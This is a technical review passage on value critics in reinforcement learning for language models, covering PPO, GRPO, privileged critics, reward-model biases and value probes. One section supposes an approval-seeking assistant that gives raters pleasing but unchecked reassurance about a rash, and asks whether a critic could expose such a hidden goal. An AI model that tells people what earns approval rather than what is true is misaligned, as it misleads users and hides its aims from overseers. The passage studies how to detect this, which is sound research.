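GPT-5 made a poor critic by itself. Its squared error was 0.129 even with the information about the policy in its prompt, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051. GPT-5 probably couldn't predict which errors this policy makes and corrects, since it had no training on the policy's results. Checking the partial solution was probably not the difficulty, because GPT-5 is much better at math than the policy.

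The critic's written analysis can be useful for inspection. In one example, the critic scored a correct opening at 0.6, then lowered the score to 0.1 when the policy dismissed a valid solution, and its analysis identified the mistake. But the critic is a separate network, so its analysis is not a record of the policy's own computation.

### Bounded forecasts and one answer per prompt

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for faults by adding changes one at a time on a task that any sound method should pass. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve at least sometimes, so the training reward should have approached 100%. With PPO, the reward collapsed. They then changed the clipping to limit the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio, which made training stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99. They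 used 0.99 to stress-test the critic because a λ below 1 lets the critic's errors into the policy's updates.

Their first repair keeps the forecast within the range of possible rewards, as TPPO also does. For rewards of 0 and 1, Qi and colleagues convert the value head's output $z$ into

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This removed the extreme forecasts and stabilized training.

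They also train the critic on the final reward alone, as VC-PPO does. Before this change, the critic's explained variance rose quickly to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic's training target had consisted largely of its own earlier forecasts, which are easy to predict whether or not they are right. A high explained variance in a training log is therefore evidence of an accurate critic only if the developers measured it against actual rewards.

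The last fault is that PPO programs commonly divide advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, which causes trouble once the policy is nearly perfect. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic always forecasts 0.99. A right answer has an advantage of +0.01, a wrong one has −0.99, and the standard deviation is about 0.1. Division turns the −0.99 into roughly −10, so a rare failure produces a large update when the policy needs little change. Qi and colleagues do not rescale the advantages.

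They then compared the full method, with one answer per prompt, against Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and the same total number of answers. The critic-based method did better on about 40,000 problems with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. It did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. On open-ended prompts, where a judge model graded the answers against a rubric, it learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. These comparisons don't count the memory and computation the critic needs.

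Some of the benefit may come from using more prompts rather than from crediting individual tokens. Choi and colleagues showed that one answer per prompt gives the least noisy gradient when the baseline comes from outside the group. A critic supplies such a baseline, so each batch can cover 16 times as many prompts.

### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique*, a study by Mistral AI, calls such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information $z$ might be the answer to a math problem, a working fix for a software bug, or the other answers in the group.

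This does not bias the policy's updates. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the token the policy is about to sample. It can therefore also use $z$ without adding bias if $z$ carries no information about that token beyond what the prefix provides. A reference answer meets this condition because the policy chooses its token without access to it. The rest of the policy's own answer and its reward do not. If the critic received the reward and returned it as the baseline, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

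This argument covers only λ = 1. At lower values, a privileged critic's errors bias the updates just as an ordinary critic's errors do.

Seeing the reference answer makes a real critic's task easier without changing the value it should predict. As Qi and colleagues point out, the prompt already determines the answer, so a perfect critic would not need to see it. After "60 + 42", an ordinary critic has to work out whether 17 × 6 is 102, while a privileged critic can compare the sum with the 102 in its input.

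*Le Critique* tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in four experiments. Two used short reasoning puzzles, with one or eight answers per prompt, and gave the critic the correct answer. In the third, the policy predicted program inputs or outputs, and the critic received the three other answers in the group and their rewards. In the fourth, the policy filled in a Sudoku one cell at a time, and the critic received the solved grid.

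The privileged critic led to the highest reward in all four experiments. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on the puzzles with eight answers, but fell slightly behind it on programs and well behind it on Sudoku. Privileged information also raised the critic's explained variance in all four. Sudoku had the largest gains in both explained variance and reward, and the puzzles with eight answers had the smallest. To judge a move in Sudoku, an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle itself.

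These results average only two or three runs per method, and the methods didn't use equal hardware. Each run with a critic used two more eight-GPU machines than the run with a group mean, which doubled the hardware for the puzzles with eight answers.

Privileged information doesn't always help the policy. In Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 problems, the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. On their set of 40,000 problems, the reference answer improved both training and test results. Rubrics raised the explained variance but didn't change the final reward.

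### TETHER mixes the group mean with the critic

*Le Critique* also proposes TETHER, a baseline for developers who already use groups and don't want to depend on an untested critic. It takes a weighted average of the RLOO baseline $b_i$ and the critic's forecast:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, which gives plain RLOO. After each batch, the program finds the weight that would have predicted that batch's rewards with the smallest squared error:

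$$\hat\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)(V-b)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(V-b)^2\big]}$$

It then moves $\rho$ a small step towards this number for the next batch. Using the updated $\rho$ on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is compared with, which would bias the update. Pan and colleagues' EVPO switches between using only the critic and only the group mean, but a mixture can predict better than either if their errors differ.

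TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks: puzzles, formal proofs checked by Lean, programs, and Sudoku. It beat the group mean on puzzles and proofs, matched it on programs, and did worse on Sudoku. Yet $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic had trained the worst policy. *Le Critique* suggests that the critic harms the policy early, before the critic has learned much, and that the policy never fully recovers.

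The weight $\rho$ is also a useful diagnostic. If it stays near 0, the critic predicts little that the group mean does not, even if the critic's explained variance is high.

### When is a critic worth its cost?

Most of these comparisons use a single batch size, and batch size matters a great deal. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the number of answers per update and used VAPO's length-dependent λ with different settings of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the final reward has a weight of about 14% in the first token's update, and with $\alpha = 1.5$, about 51%.

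The math runs used a 3-billion-parameter model, and the terminal runs used a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by typing commands in up to 64 turns. Scores are averaged over five benchmarks for math and two for terminal tasks. PPO used a pretrained, privileged critic and one answer per prompt.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
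| Math | 4 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Math | 64 | 44.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. A math version of PPO that relied much more on the critic ($\alpha = 0.1$) fell behind, with 46.9% at the largest batch size.

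Wei and colleagues explain this pattern by looking at the direction of the update. Each method has an alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient. It also has a noise scale $\nu$, the variance of its updates relative to the squared length of the average one. With $B$ answers per update, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

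$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term, but it cannot raise the expected cosine above the alignment $c$. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 128 answers, PPO's expected cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 8,192 answers, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.90. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic reduces PPO's noise but adds a lasting error in direction, so it helps only while noise is the bigger problem.

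They measured alignment and noise scale in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. In the robot task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. PPO always had the lower alignment, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. With longer episodes, GRPO also needed larger batches to catch up with PPO. They did not measure either quantity for language models, where the formula is only a plausible explanation of the scores.

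PPO can save a lot of computation when answers take a lot of computation to generate. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, 33.8% to 32.9%, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. This excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining shared by several runs, but even with all 50 added, PPO used less than half as much computation. However, each terminal result comes from a single training run, and at 2,048 answers GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

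### Agents that make one attempt per task

Group methods are awkward for agents, whose attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. The training program has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and if the policy changes in the meantime, the finished attempts become outdated. Some settings also allow only one attempt at a task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or SAO, therefore trains on each attempt separately.

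A single attempt has no group to supply its baseline, so SAO uses a critic. According to Qi and colleagues, SAO updates the critic more often than the policy and freezes the critic's attention layers so that its forecasts keep up with the changing policy. A successor, *Li²SAO* (2026), applies the approach to software-engineering tasks with up to 300 turns per attempt.

SAO appeared in July 2026, and *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* followed in August. Researchers are using critics again, especially for long tasks, though these papers do not show which methods companies use for their largest models.

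### Does a better training aid give a better readout?

For inspection, the reasoning critic is the most promising repair, because Shan and colleagues tested it directly against sampled values and found that it got better at ranking alternatives. Privileged critics have the highest explained variance, but that number is easy to misread.

Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary math critic with a privileged one, which sees the reference answer, at different points in the policy's answer. Near the beginning, the two explained almost the same share of the variance in rewards. At the last token, the privileged critic explained 97% and the ordinary one 53%. By then there is nothing left to predict about the policy's behavior, so the ordinary critic has to judge whether the answer is right, while the privileged one only has to compare it with the reference. The privileged critic's extra accuracy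 therefore comes from the answer key, not from predicting the policy better. It also did little for training, since policies trained with the two critics differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 points at every batch size.

Suppose the answer key for 17 × 6 mistakenly lists 112, and the policy has written "60 + 42 =". The policy will almost certainly continue with 102, and the checker will reject it. A good privileged critic, which sees the answer key, would forecast a reward near 0, while an ordinary critic that had not trained on this faulty prompt would forecast one near 1. The privileged forecast is the better estimate of value, because value depends on the checker. But the policy's hidden states are the same whether the key lists 102 or 112, so the low forecast cannot be evidence that the policy has detected an error.

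A privileged critic can therefore help a researcher find the token at which an answer went wrong, but it can't show whether the model had any sign of the error. To test how much the critic's forecast depends on the reference answer, the researcher could run the critic on the same prefix with several different references. Any change in the forecast must come from the reference, which the policy never received.

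## How much did the critic in RLHF reveal about a model's goal?

Developers who trained assistants with PPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had a critic, a network that forecast approval at every token of an answer. Most of them discarded it. Whether the critic could have revealed an assistant's goal depends on what its forecast was based on and how much of that came from the assistant.

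### What the forecast contains

An RLHF critic forecasts the reward model's score minus the remaining penalties for drifting from the reference model, and these penalties can be a large part of the forecast. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, trained a policy to write non-toxic text, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.15. If such a policy makes each token of a 20-token continuation 20% more probable than the reference model does, the penalties add up to 20 × 0.15 × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.55, more than half the maximum reward. An accurate critic subtracts all of this at the start and almost none near the end. Its forecast therefore rises by about 0.03 per token even if the expected toxicity never changes, and a researcher could easily mistake this rise for progress.

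Some PPO programs also make a saved critic hard to interpret, because they rescale the rewards in each batch without recording the factor, or adjust the penalty coefficient during training without saving its final value. A researcher with a critic from such a run could still compare its forecasts for two prefixes, but could not convert the difference into points of reward-model score or separate out the penalty.

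### Two assistants with the same critic readings

Suppose one assistant aims to tell the truth and another aims to say whatever its raters will approve of. The raters look up the facts before they rate an answer. A user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right?" Correcting the user serves both aims, so both assistants do it 95% of the time and mistakenly agree 5% of the time. The reward model gives 2 points for the correction and −1 for agreement. Ignoring the penalty, the prompt has a value of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) = 1.85 for both assistants, which rises to 2 after "No" and falls to −1 after "Yes".

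A more accurate critic would not help, because a policy affects value only through the probabilities it gives to tokens, and here those are the same.

The assistants' answers differ once a user asks about something the raters could not check, such as whether a rash is harmless. The truthful assistant recommends seeing a doctor, and the other offers reassurance. If the reward model gives 0.5 points for the recommendation and 1.5 for reassurance, the true values differ too. A critic in a separate network would not reflect this difference, because training adjusts it only on the prefixes and rewards of the training answers, which were the same for both assistants. Two critics that start with the same weights and train on the same data in the same order end up identical, so they predict the same value for the rash question, and at least one of them is wrong.

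*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic is often a value head attached to the policy. Such a head takes the policy's hidden states as input, and these might differ between the two assistants even when their answers agree. But training adjusts the head only to predict scores, so nothing in training would make its output reveal the difference in aims.

### A saved critic can steer the policy

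Liu, Cohen and colleagues showed that critics of this kind contain usable information. They observed that most developers deploy only the policy after PPO, and that the critic's checkpoints are "either unsaved or unreleased". Their method, PPO-MCTS, keeps the critic and uses it to choose words through Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go.

Before writing each token, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. From a prefix $s$, it repeatedly follows the token $a$ that maximizes

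$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$, $N$ counts earlier visits and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors tokens with a high estimated return, and the second favors tokens that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried. When the program reaches a new prefix, the critic estimates its value, and the program uses this estimate to update every $Q$ on the path back to the start. After 10 to 50 such rounds, depending on the task, it chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each candidate.

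In one example, the policy has to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The search changes the most likely next word from "bad" to "person", and the resulting continuation is positive.

| Task | Measure | PPO policy alone | With critic and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative text | share with the desired sentiment | 52.4% | 86.7% |
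| Negative continuations of positive text | share with the desired sentiment | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Less toxic continuations | highest toxicity in 25 samples, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Background facts for commonsense questions | accuracy of a model that reads them | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Helpful and harmless chatbot | average reward-model score | 1.718 | 1.753 |

Human judges also preferred the steered text on sentiment and toxicity, and the chatbot's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The gain on commonsense questions looks tiny, but the policy's facts had raised accuracy by only 3.6 points before steering.

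Much of the improvement on sentiment came from the search. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues replaced the critic with the reward model, here a sentiment classifier, the search still produced positive text 81.0% of the time, so the critic contributed about 6 percentage points. On the chatbot task, the same replacement lowered the average score to 1.700, below that of the policy alone. A sentiment classifier can probably judge half a sentence reasonably well, but a reward model for whole replies scores fragments unreliably, so the critic matters more on the chatbot task.

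The critic was no use for comparing finished texts. Choosing the best of 50 samples by the critic's output gave positive text 51.5% of the time, no better than taking a single sample. Choosing by the reward model gave 72.2%. The critic probably failed because PPO never trains it to match the reward on completed text.

### Does the critic add anything to the reward model?

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that training a critic during RLHF is redundant. Human judgments enter only through the preference data used to train the reward model, so the critic cannot contain more information about human preferences than those data. The paper's method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, skips the reward model, fits a value model directly to the preference data and freezes it while the policy trains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way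 scored 39.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 34.1 for GRPO.

The paper supports the argument with a lemma. If the values derived from the reward model and those of the pretrained value model are both within $\epsilon$ of the true $Q^\pi$, then the two lead to nearly the same policy update, with a difference that shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. This follows almost immediately, since two estimates within $\epsilon$ of the same number are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The lemma doesn't show whether either kind of training gets that close.

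The argument about information is sound if it concerns only what people prefer. But value also depends on the policy, so a critic contains information about what the policy tends to write, which can't be learned from the preference data. Huang, Wang and colleagues account for this by also giving their value model samples of the policy's answers to other questions.

A developer who still has the policy, the reward model and the reference model can replace the old critic with Monte Carlo estimates. Outsiders often lack one of these models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major industry or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model by then.

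If PPO's critic kept all the information in the preference data, it should rank answers about as well as a value model trained directly on that data. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested both on pairs of good and bad answers, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Test data | Base model | Pretrained value model | PPO critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (same source as training) | Llama 3 8B | 68.1% | 60.6% |
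| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| HH-RLHF (new source) | Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 60.8% | 53.8% |

The critic contains some information about preferences, but less than the data could have provided. The test is somewhat unfair to the critic, though. It seems to have averaged the forecasts over all tokens of an answer, since the pretrained model's figures on UltraFeedback match those the paper gives for that method. Other models wrote the answers, but a critic's forecast early in an answer predicts how its own policy would finish. A high forecast can therefore be correct even if the answer as written turns out badly.

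A reward model and a value model can also score responses differently when they are trained on the same data. On the benchmark RewardBench, a reward model trained with Llama 3 8B was right on 95.5% of easy chat comparisons and 65.4% of reasoning comparisons, while a value model trained with Llama 3 8B on the same data was right on 88.3% and 79.2%. A researcher who inspected only one of them could get a misleading picture of what the raters had preferred.

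The paper presents its value model as interpretable at the level of tokens, and illustrates this with two answers to the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" One begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The value after "not" is 0.21, which the paper interprets as credit for the decisive word. The value after "is" in the wrong answer is −0.62, which it interprets as a penalty. But the two answers are identical up to and including "is", and in the correct answer the value at that point is −0.26. The values for identical text therefore differ by 0.36, while the rise at "not" is only 0.47. The value model's extra input, which describes the policy, may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a chart of these values can look meaningful and still be an unreliable guide to single words.

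*VRPO* (2026) uses the critic more actively, to filter out errors in the reward. It trains the critic with extra losses based on a frozen language model's entropy and perplexity, and restricts the information that can reach the critic's forecast. Policies trained this way did better than PPO- and GRPO-trained policies on dialogue, math and science questions. This doesn't contradict the redundancy argument, because the added information comes from the frozen language model and the design of the network, not from further human judgments. But it makes inspection harder, because a critic that corrects the reward is a less faithful record of what the reward model rewarded.

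### What researchers found by inspecting reward models

The critic learns about preferences from the reward model, so one can also examine the reward model directly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Gemma.

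The rankings differed a great deal, even between models from the same developer. One model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence and abuse at the bottom. Another gave high scores to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery", and its lowest-ranked entries were mostly fragments of computer code. Some models also gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers used to train for harmlessness.

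Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After accounting for how positive each word was, this effect was still statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for a question about the worst thing. When the question was positive, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, which could matter if training is meant to steer a policy away from harm.

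Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma to the token probabilities of the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward model therefore reflects its pretraining as well as its raters, and a critic initialized as a copy of it has the same biases at the start of training.

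These results are more specific than anything researchers have read from an RLHF critic. They identify words and groups of people that the training signal rewards or penalizes, and developers can act on that information. But one-word answers are unlike the full replies that reward models normally compare, although Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences. The scores also cannot show whether a policy trained on them learned the same preferences. When the team looked at the token probabilities of tuned policies, common openings such as "The" and "A" dominated.

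### Looking for the feedback inside the policy

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy itself. In the first experiment, the researchers used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively. The reward was the sum of human ratings for the individual words, scaled down and capped, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had been rewarded for.

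The researchers chose the five layers that had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders on them. These networks re-express a layer's activity in terms of a few active features at a time. The researchers then wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the model's activity for the positive or negative word and its activity for the neutral one as a measure of the feedback implicit in the model. Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict this measure from the features and compared its predictions with the human ratings.

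The probes' rankings of words hardly agreed with the human rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 for the three models, and only the last was statistically significant. One model's probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while the human rating was +2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, with the correct sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words across the models.

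On two further tasks, one training for helpful and harmless answers and the other for toxic ones, probes only had to separate rewarded from unrewarded text, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. The texts were deliberate rewrites that differed in toxicity or danger, and a language model may well represent such differences before any feedback. The main results include no untuned model for comparison, so they don't establish that the feedback created what the probes detected.

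Marks and colleagues also intervened in the policies by setting to zero the features that GPT-4 had identified as related to the sentiment task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The effects are small, but this kind of experiment tests what the policy's behavior depends on. Changing a separate critic's features after training would not test this, because the policy's behavior would stay the same.

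### Has anyone opened up a critic?

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that had looked inside a critic used to train an assistant on human preferences to see which features drive its forecasts. The closest work is on other kinds of critic.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, the study that found critics' forecasts to be too flat, did examine hidden states and gradients. Within a typical answer, the critic's hidden states varied along only about four independent directions (a median of 4.33 by the study's measure). Applying the loss at only three widely spaced points per answer raised this to 5.63 and reduced the critic's error by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer. These measurements show how finely the critic distinguishes between prefixes, but not what it responds to. The task was also math with a right-or-wrong reward and no reference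 penalty, which leaves little room for a reward model's preferences to have an effect.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a critic's values token by token through a grade-school math problem and notes that GRPO could not produce such a plot. That critic is a small network attached to a different kind of policy, one that chooses which internal features of a language model to amplify. The critic predicts how successful those choices will be.

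In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a PPO critic's output at the last token as a confidence score for a math answer, and found it a strong baseline for judging uncertainty. For individual claims, they left out the intermediate reasoning because confidence is ambiguous there. A sentence that correctly identifies an earlier mistake may itself be certain but still lower the expected chance of success. For the same reason, a drop in an RLHF critic's predicted reward would not mean that the latest sentence was false or unwelcome.

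A critic's internal parts may also lack a stable meaning. Wang and colleagues tried a version of their critic with one output for the prompt's starting value and another for the changes that follow. Training divided the forecast between the two outputs differently from run to run. A researcher who interpreted either output alone could reach different conclusions about critics trained in the same way.

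### Reward that the policy leaves uncollected

Unlike a reward model that scores only whole replies, a critic can show where in a reply the expected reward changes. It can be run on thousands of replies to find the most interesting cases for compute-heavy sampling. If an accurate critic's forecast fell whenever a reply contradicted the user, that would be good evidence that the reward model penalizes contradiction. But it would not distinguish an assistant that contradicts people out of concern for the truth from one that does so by accident.

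To learn about the goal, a researcher needs situations in which the policy could earn more and doesn't. The relevant quantity is the gap

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

between the value after the best available token and the value of continuing as usual. In the example of the rash, the truthful assistant passes up 1.5 points for reassurance and gets 0.5, a gap of 1.0. The approval-seeking assistant has no gap. Repeated over many prompts, the pattern would suggest that the first assistant's behavior is organized around something other than the score.

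A gap between the policy and its critic can also arise because the policy has not finished learning, as happened in the sentiment experiment. After 100 steps of PPO training to write positive text, the policy did so 52.4% of the time, while search with its critic reached 86.7%. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues continued training to 1,000 steps, the policy reached 86.3% without any search, although its text became less fluent. The gap at 100 steps was not evidence that the policy secretly preferred negative text.

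Longer training rules out that explanation, but it also tends to close the gaps, whatever caused them. The gaps are most likely to remain on prompts unlike those in training, where the critic was not trained to make forecasts. The researcher would have to sample answers to those prompts and score them with the reward model, and neither step requires a critic.

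## Is value information still present inside a model trained without a critic?

GRPO trains no critic, but the policy's hidden states may still contain much of what a critic would have learned. Value probes trained on hidden states predict better than chance whether a model will answer correctly. It is unclear what these probes measure, though, because a probe can beat chance using only information about how hard the question is.

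### How to train a value probe

The researcher samples answers to many prompts from the finished policy and scores them with a checker. For each answer, they record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token of the prompt, and fit a predictor to the rewards. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat V(s) = w \cdot h(s) + c$$

A critic's value head uses the same formula, but critic training usually adjusts the whole network beneath the head, so the network can learn to compute value. Probe training changes only $w$ and $c$, so a linear probe works only if the hidden state already contains value information that a weighted sum can extract. A probe with several layers can do some of the computing itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model itself computes value.

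What a probe measures also depends on where in the text it is applied. At the end of the prompt, it predicts success from the question alone, while at the end of the answer it only classifies a finished answer as right or wrong. A critic's predictions are most useful between those two points, and few probe studies test there.

### A few coordinates are enough to predict success

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, or coordinates. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the coordinates that contain information about success. Their probe is a small network with one hidden layer. They trained it by bootstrapping, which fits each forecast to the next one and only the last forecast to the reward. They chose this method because fitting every forecast directly to the reward might teach the probe to rely on fixed features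 of the question.

Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the size of the trained probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and tested how well the rest predicted success from the prompt alone. The AUC hardly fell even when only the top 1% remained, about 36 of 3,584 coordinates in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They call these coordinates "value neurons" and found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models and on math, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

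It is not very surprising that so few coordinates are enough, because the probe only has to estimate the probability that the answer is right, and one coordinate could in principle hold that number. The pruning test doesn't show that the other 99% of coordinates lack this information, since a model may represent it in many places.

The forecasts are only modestly accurate. The table gives the average AUC for four models on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on ARC's science questions.

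| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 |

For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length beat the value neurons on both benchmarks, scoring 0.77 to their 0.71 on math and 0.65 to their 0.63 on science. The comparison slightly favors the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues report the neurons' scores at whichever pruning level worked best.

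The linear probe in the table is their version of a method from *No Answer Needed* (2025), by Cencerrado and colleagues, which predicts correctness from the question alone. Its AUC ranged from 0.70 for Qwen3.5-0.8B on math to 0.50, or chance, for Gemma-3-4B on science. A probe design that works for one model and task can therefore fail completely on another.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a trained probe carries over to new problems. A probe trained on Llama's results on MATH500 reached an AUC of 0.69 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, compared with 0.66 for question length. Both datasets are math, so this is a fairly easy case.

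### What happens when the value neurons are set to zero

A probe shows only that hidden states and outcomes are correlated. To test whether the model depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set them to zero in one layer at a time while Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo solved the MATH500 problems. Each intervention zeroed 1% of the layer's coordinates. The controls were a random 1%, the 1% that mattered most to a probe trained to predict the next token, and the 1% picked by Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of both weights and activations. Without intervention, accuracy was 75.2%.

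| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but it may not use them to estimate value. Coordinates that track the current equation would also be essential for math, and a probe could predict value from them because the model does better when it tracks the equation well.

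Xu and colleagues tested how zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 affects different tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. It changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions. They take this as a sign that these neurons may be specifically related to reward.

But a model can also fail to recall a fact, so an estimate of expected success should be just as relevant for factual recall. The result fits better with coordinates that matter for multi-step reasoning, whatever they represent. Answer length could also explain the result. If the intervention gave each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer, a 10-token answer would avoid this 98% of the time, but a 350-token answer only half the time. Zeroing also did the least damage to math in layer 2, so the control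 would be more convincing in layer 5, where math accuracy fell to 1.2%.

Other claims of this kind have failed under closer testing. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) re-examined several parallels between language models and brains, including a "double dissociation" for language, in which damaging one part of a system impairs one ability and spares another, and damaging a different part does the reverse. The dissociation disappeared when the researchers resampled the data and varied the method for attributing behavior to parts of the model. The evidence for value neurons is of a weaker kind, since no matching intervention impaired factual recall and spared reasoning.

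Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates might also overlap with those that have unusually large values, and zeroing large values can disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. The 27-point drop with Wanda in layer 3 shows that this layer is sensitive to other choices of coordinates.

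Some of the paper's controls count against the size explanation. In layer 2, zeroing outlier coordinates of four known kinds, including "massive activations", lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for zeroing the value neurons. The value neurons also overlapped with the coordinates chosen by the next-token probe by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. If large coordinates attracted large weights in every probe, the overlap should have been much greater. The paper's acknowledgements mention an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson, but a literature search in December 2026 did not find its results.

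### "Dopamine" coordinates and changes in value

Dopamine cells in the brain respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues looked for coordinates that behave in a similar way during an answer. They divided each answer into paragraphs, estimated the value after every paragraph by sampling continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change:

$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

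With $\gamma$ close to 1, this is almost exactly a paragraph's advantage in VinePPO. The probe's input is the average hidden state over the paragraph, after rescaling each coordinate by its mean and spread over the whole answer. The probe is trained and evaluated only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3.

As before, a small share of the coordinates predicted about as well as all of them. One such coordinate, 1517 in layer 5, rises sharply in published examples when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes an error. The earlier paper *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reported related signals in Llama 3 70B, but there the model was learning to solve reinforcement learning problems presented in its prompt rather than forecasting its own success at answering a question.

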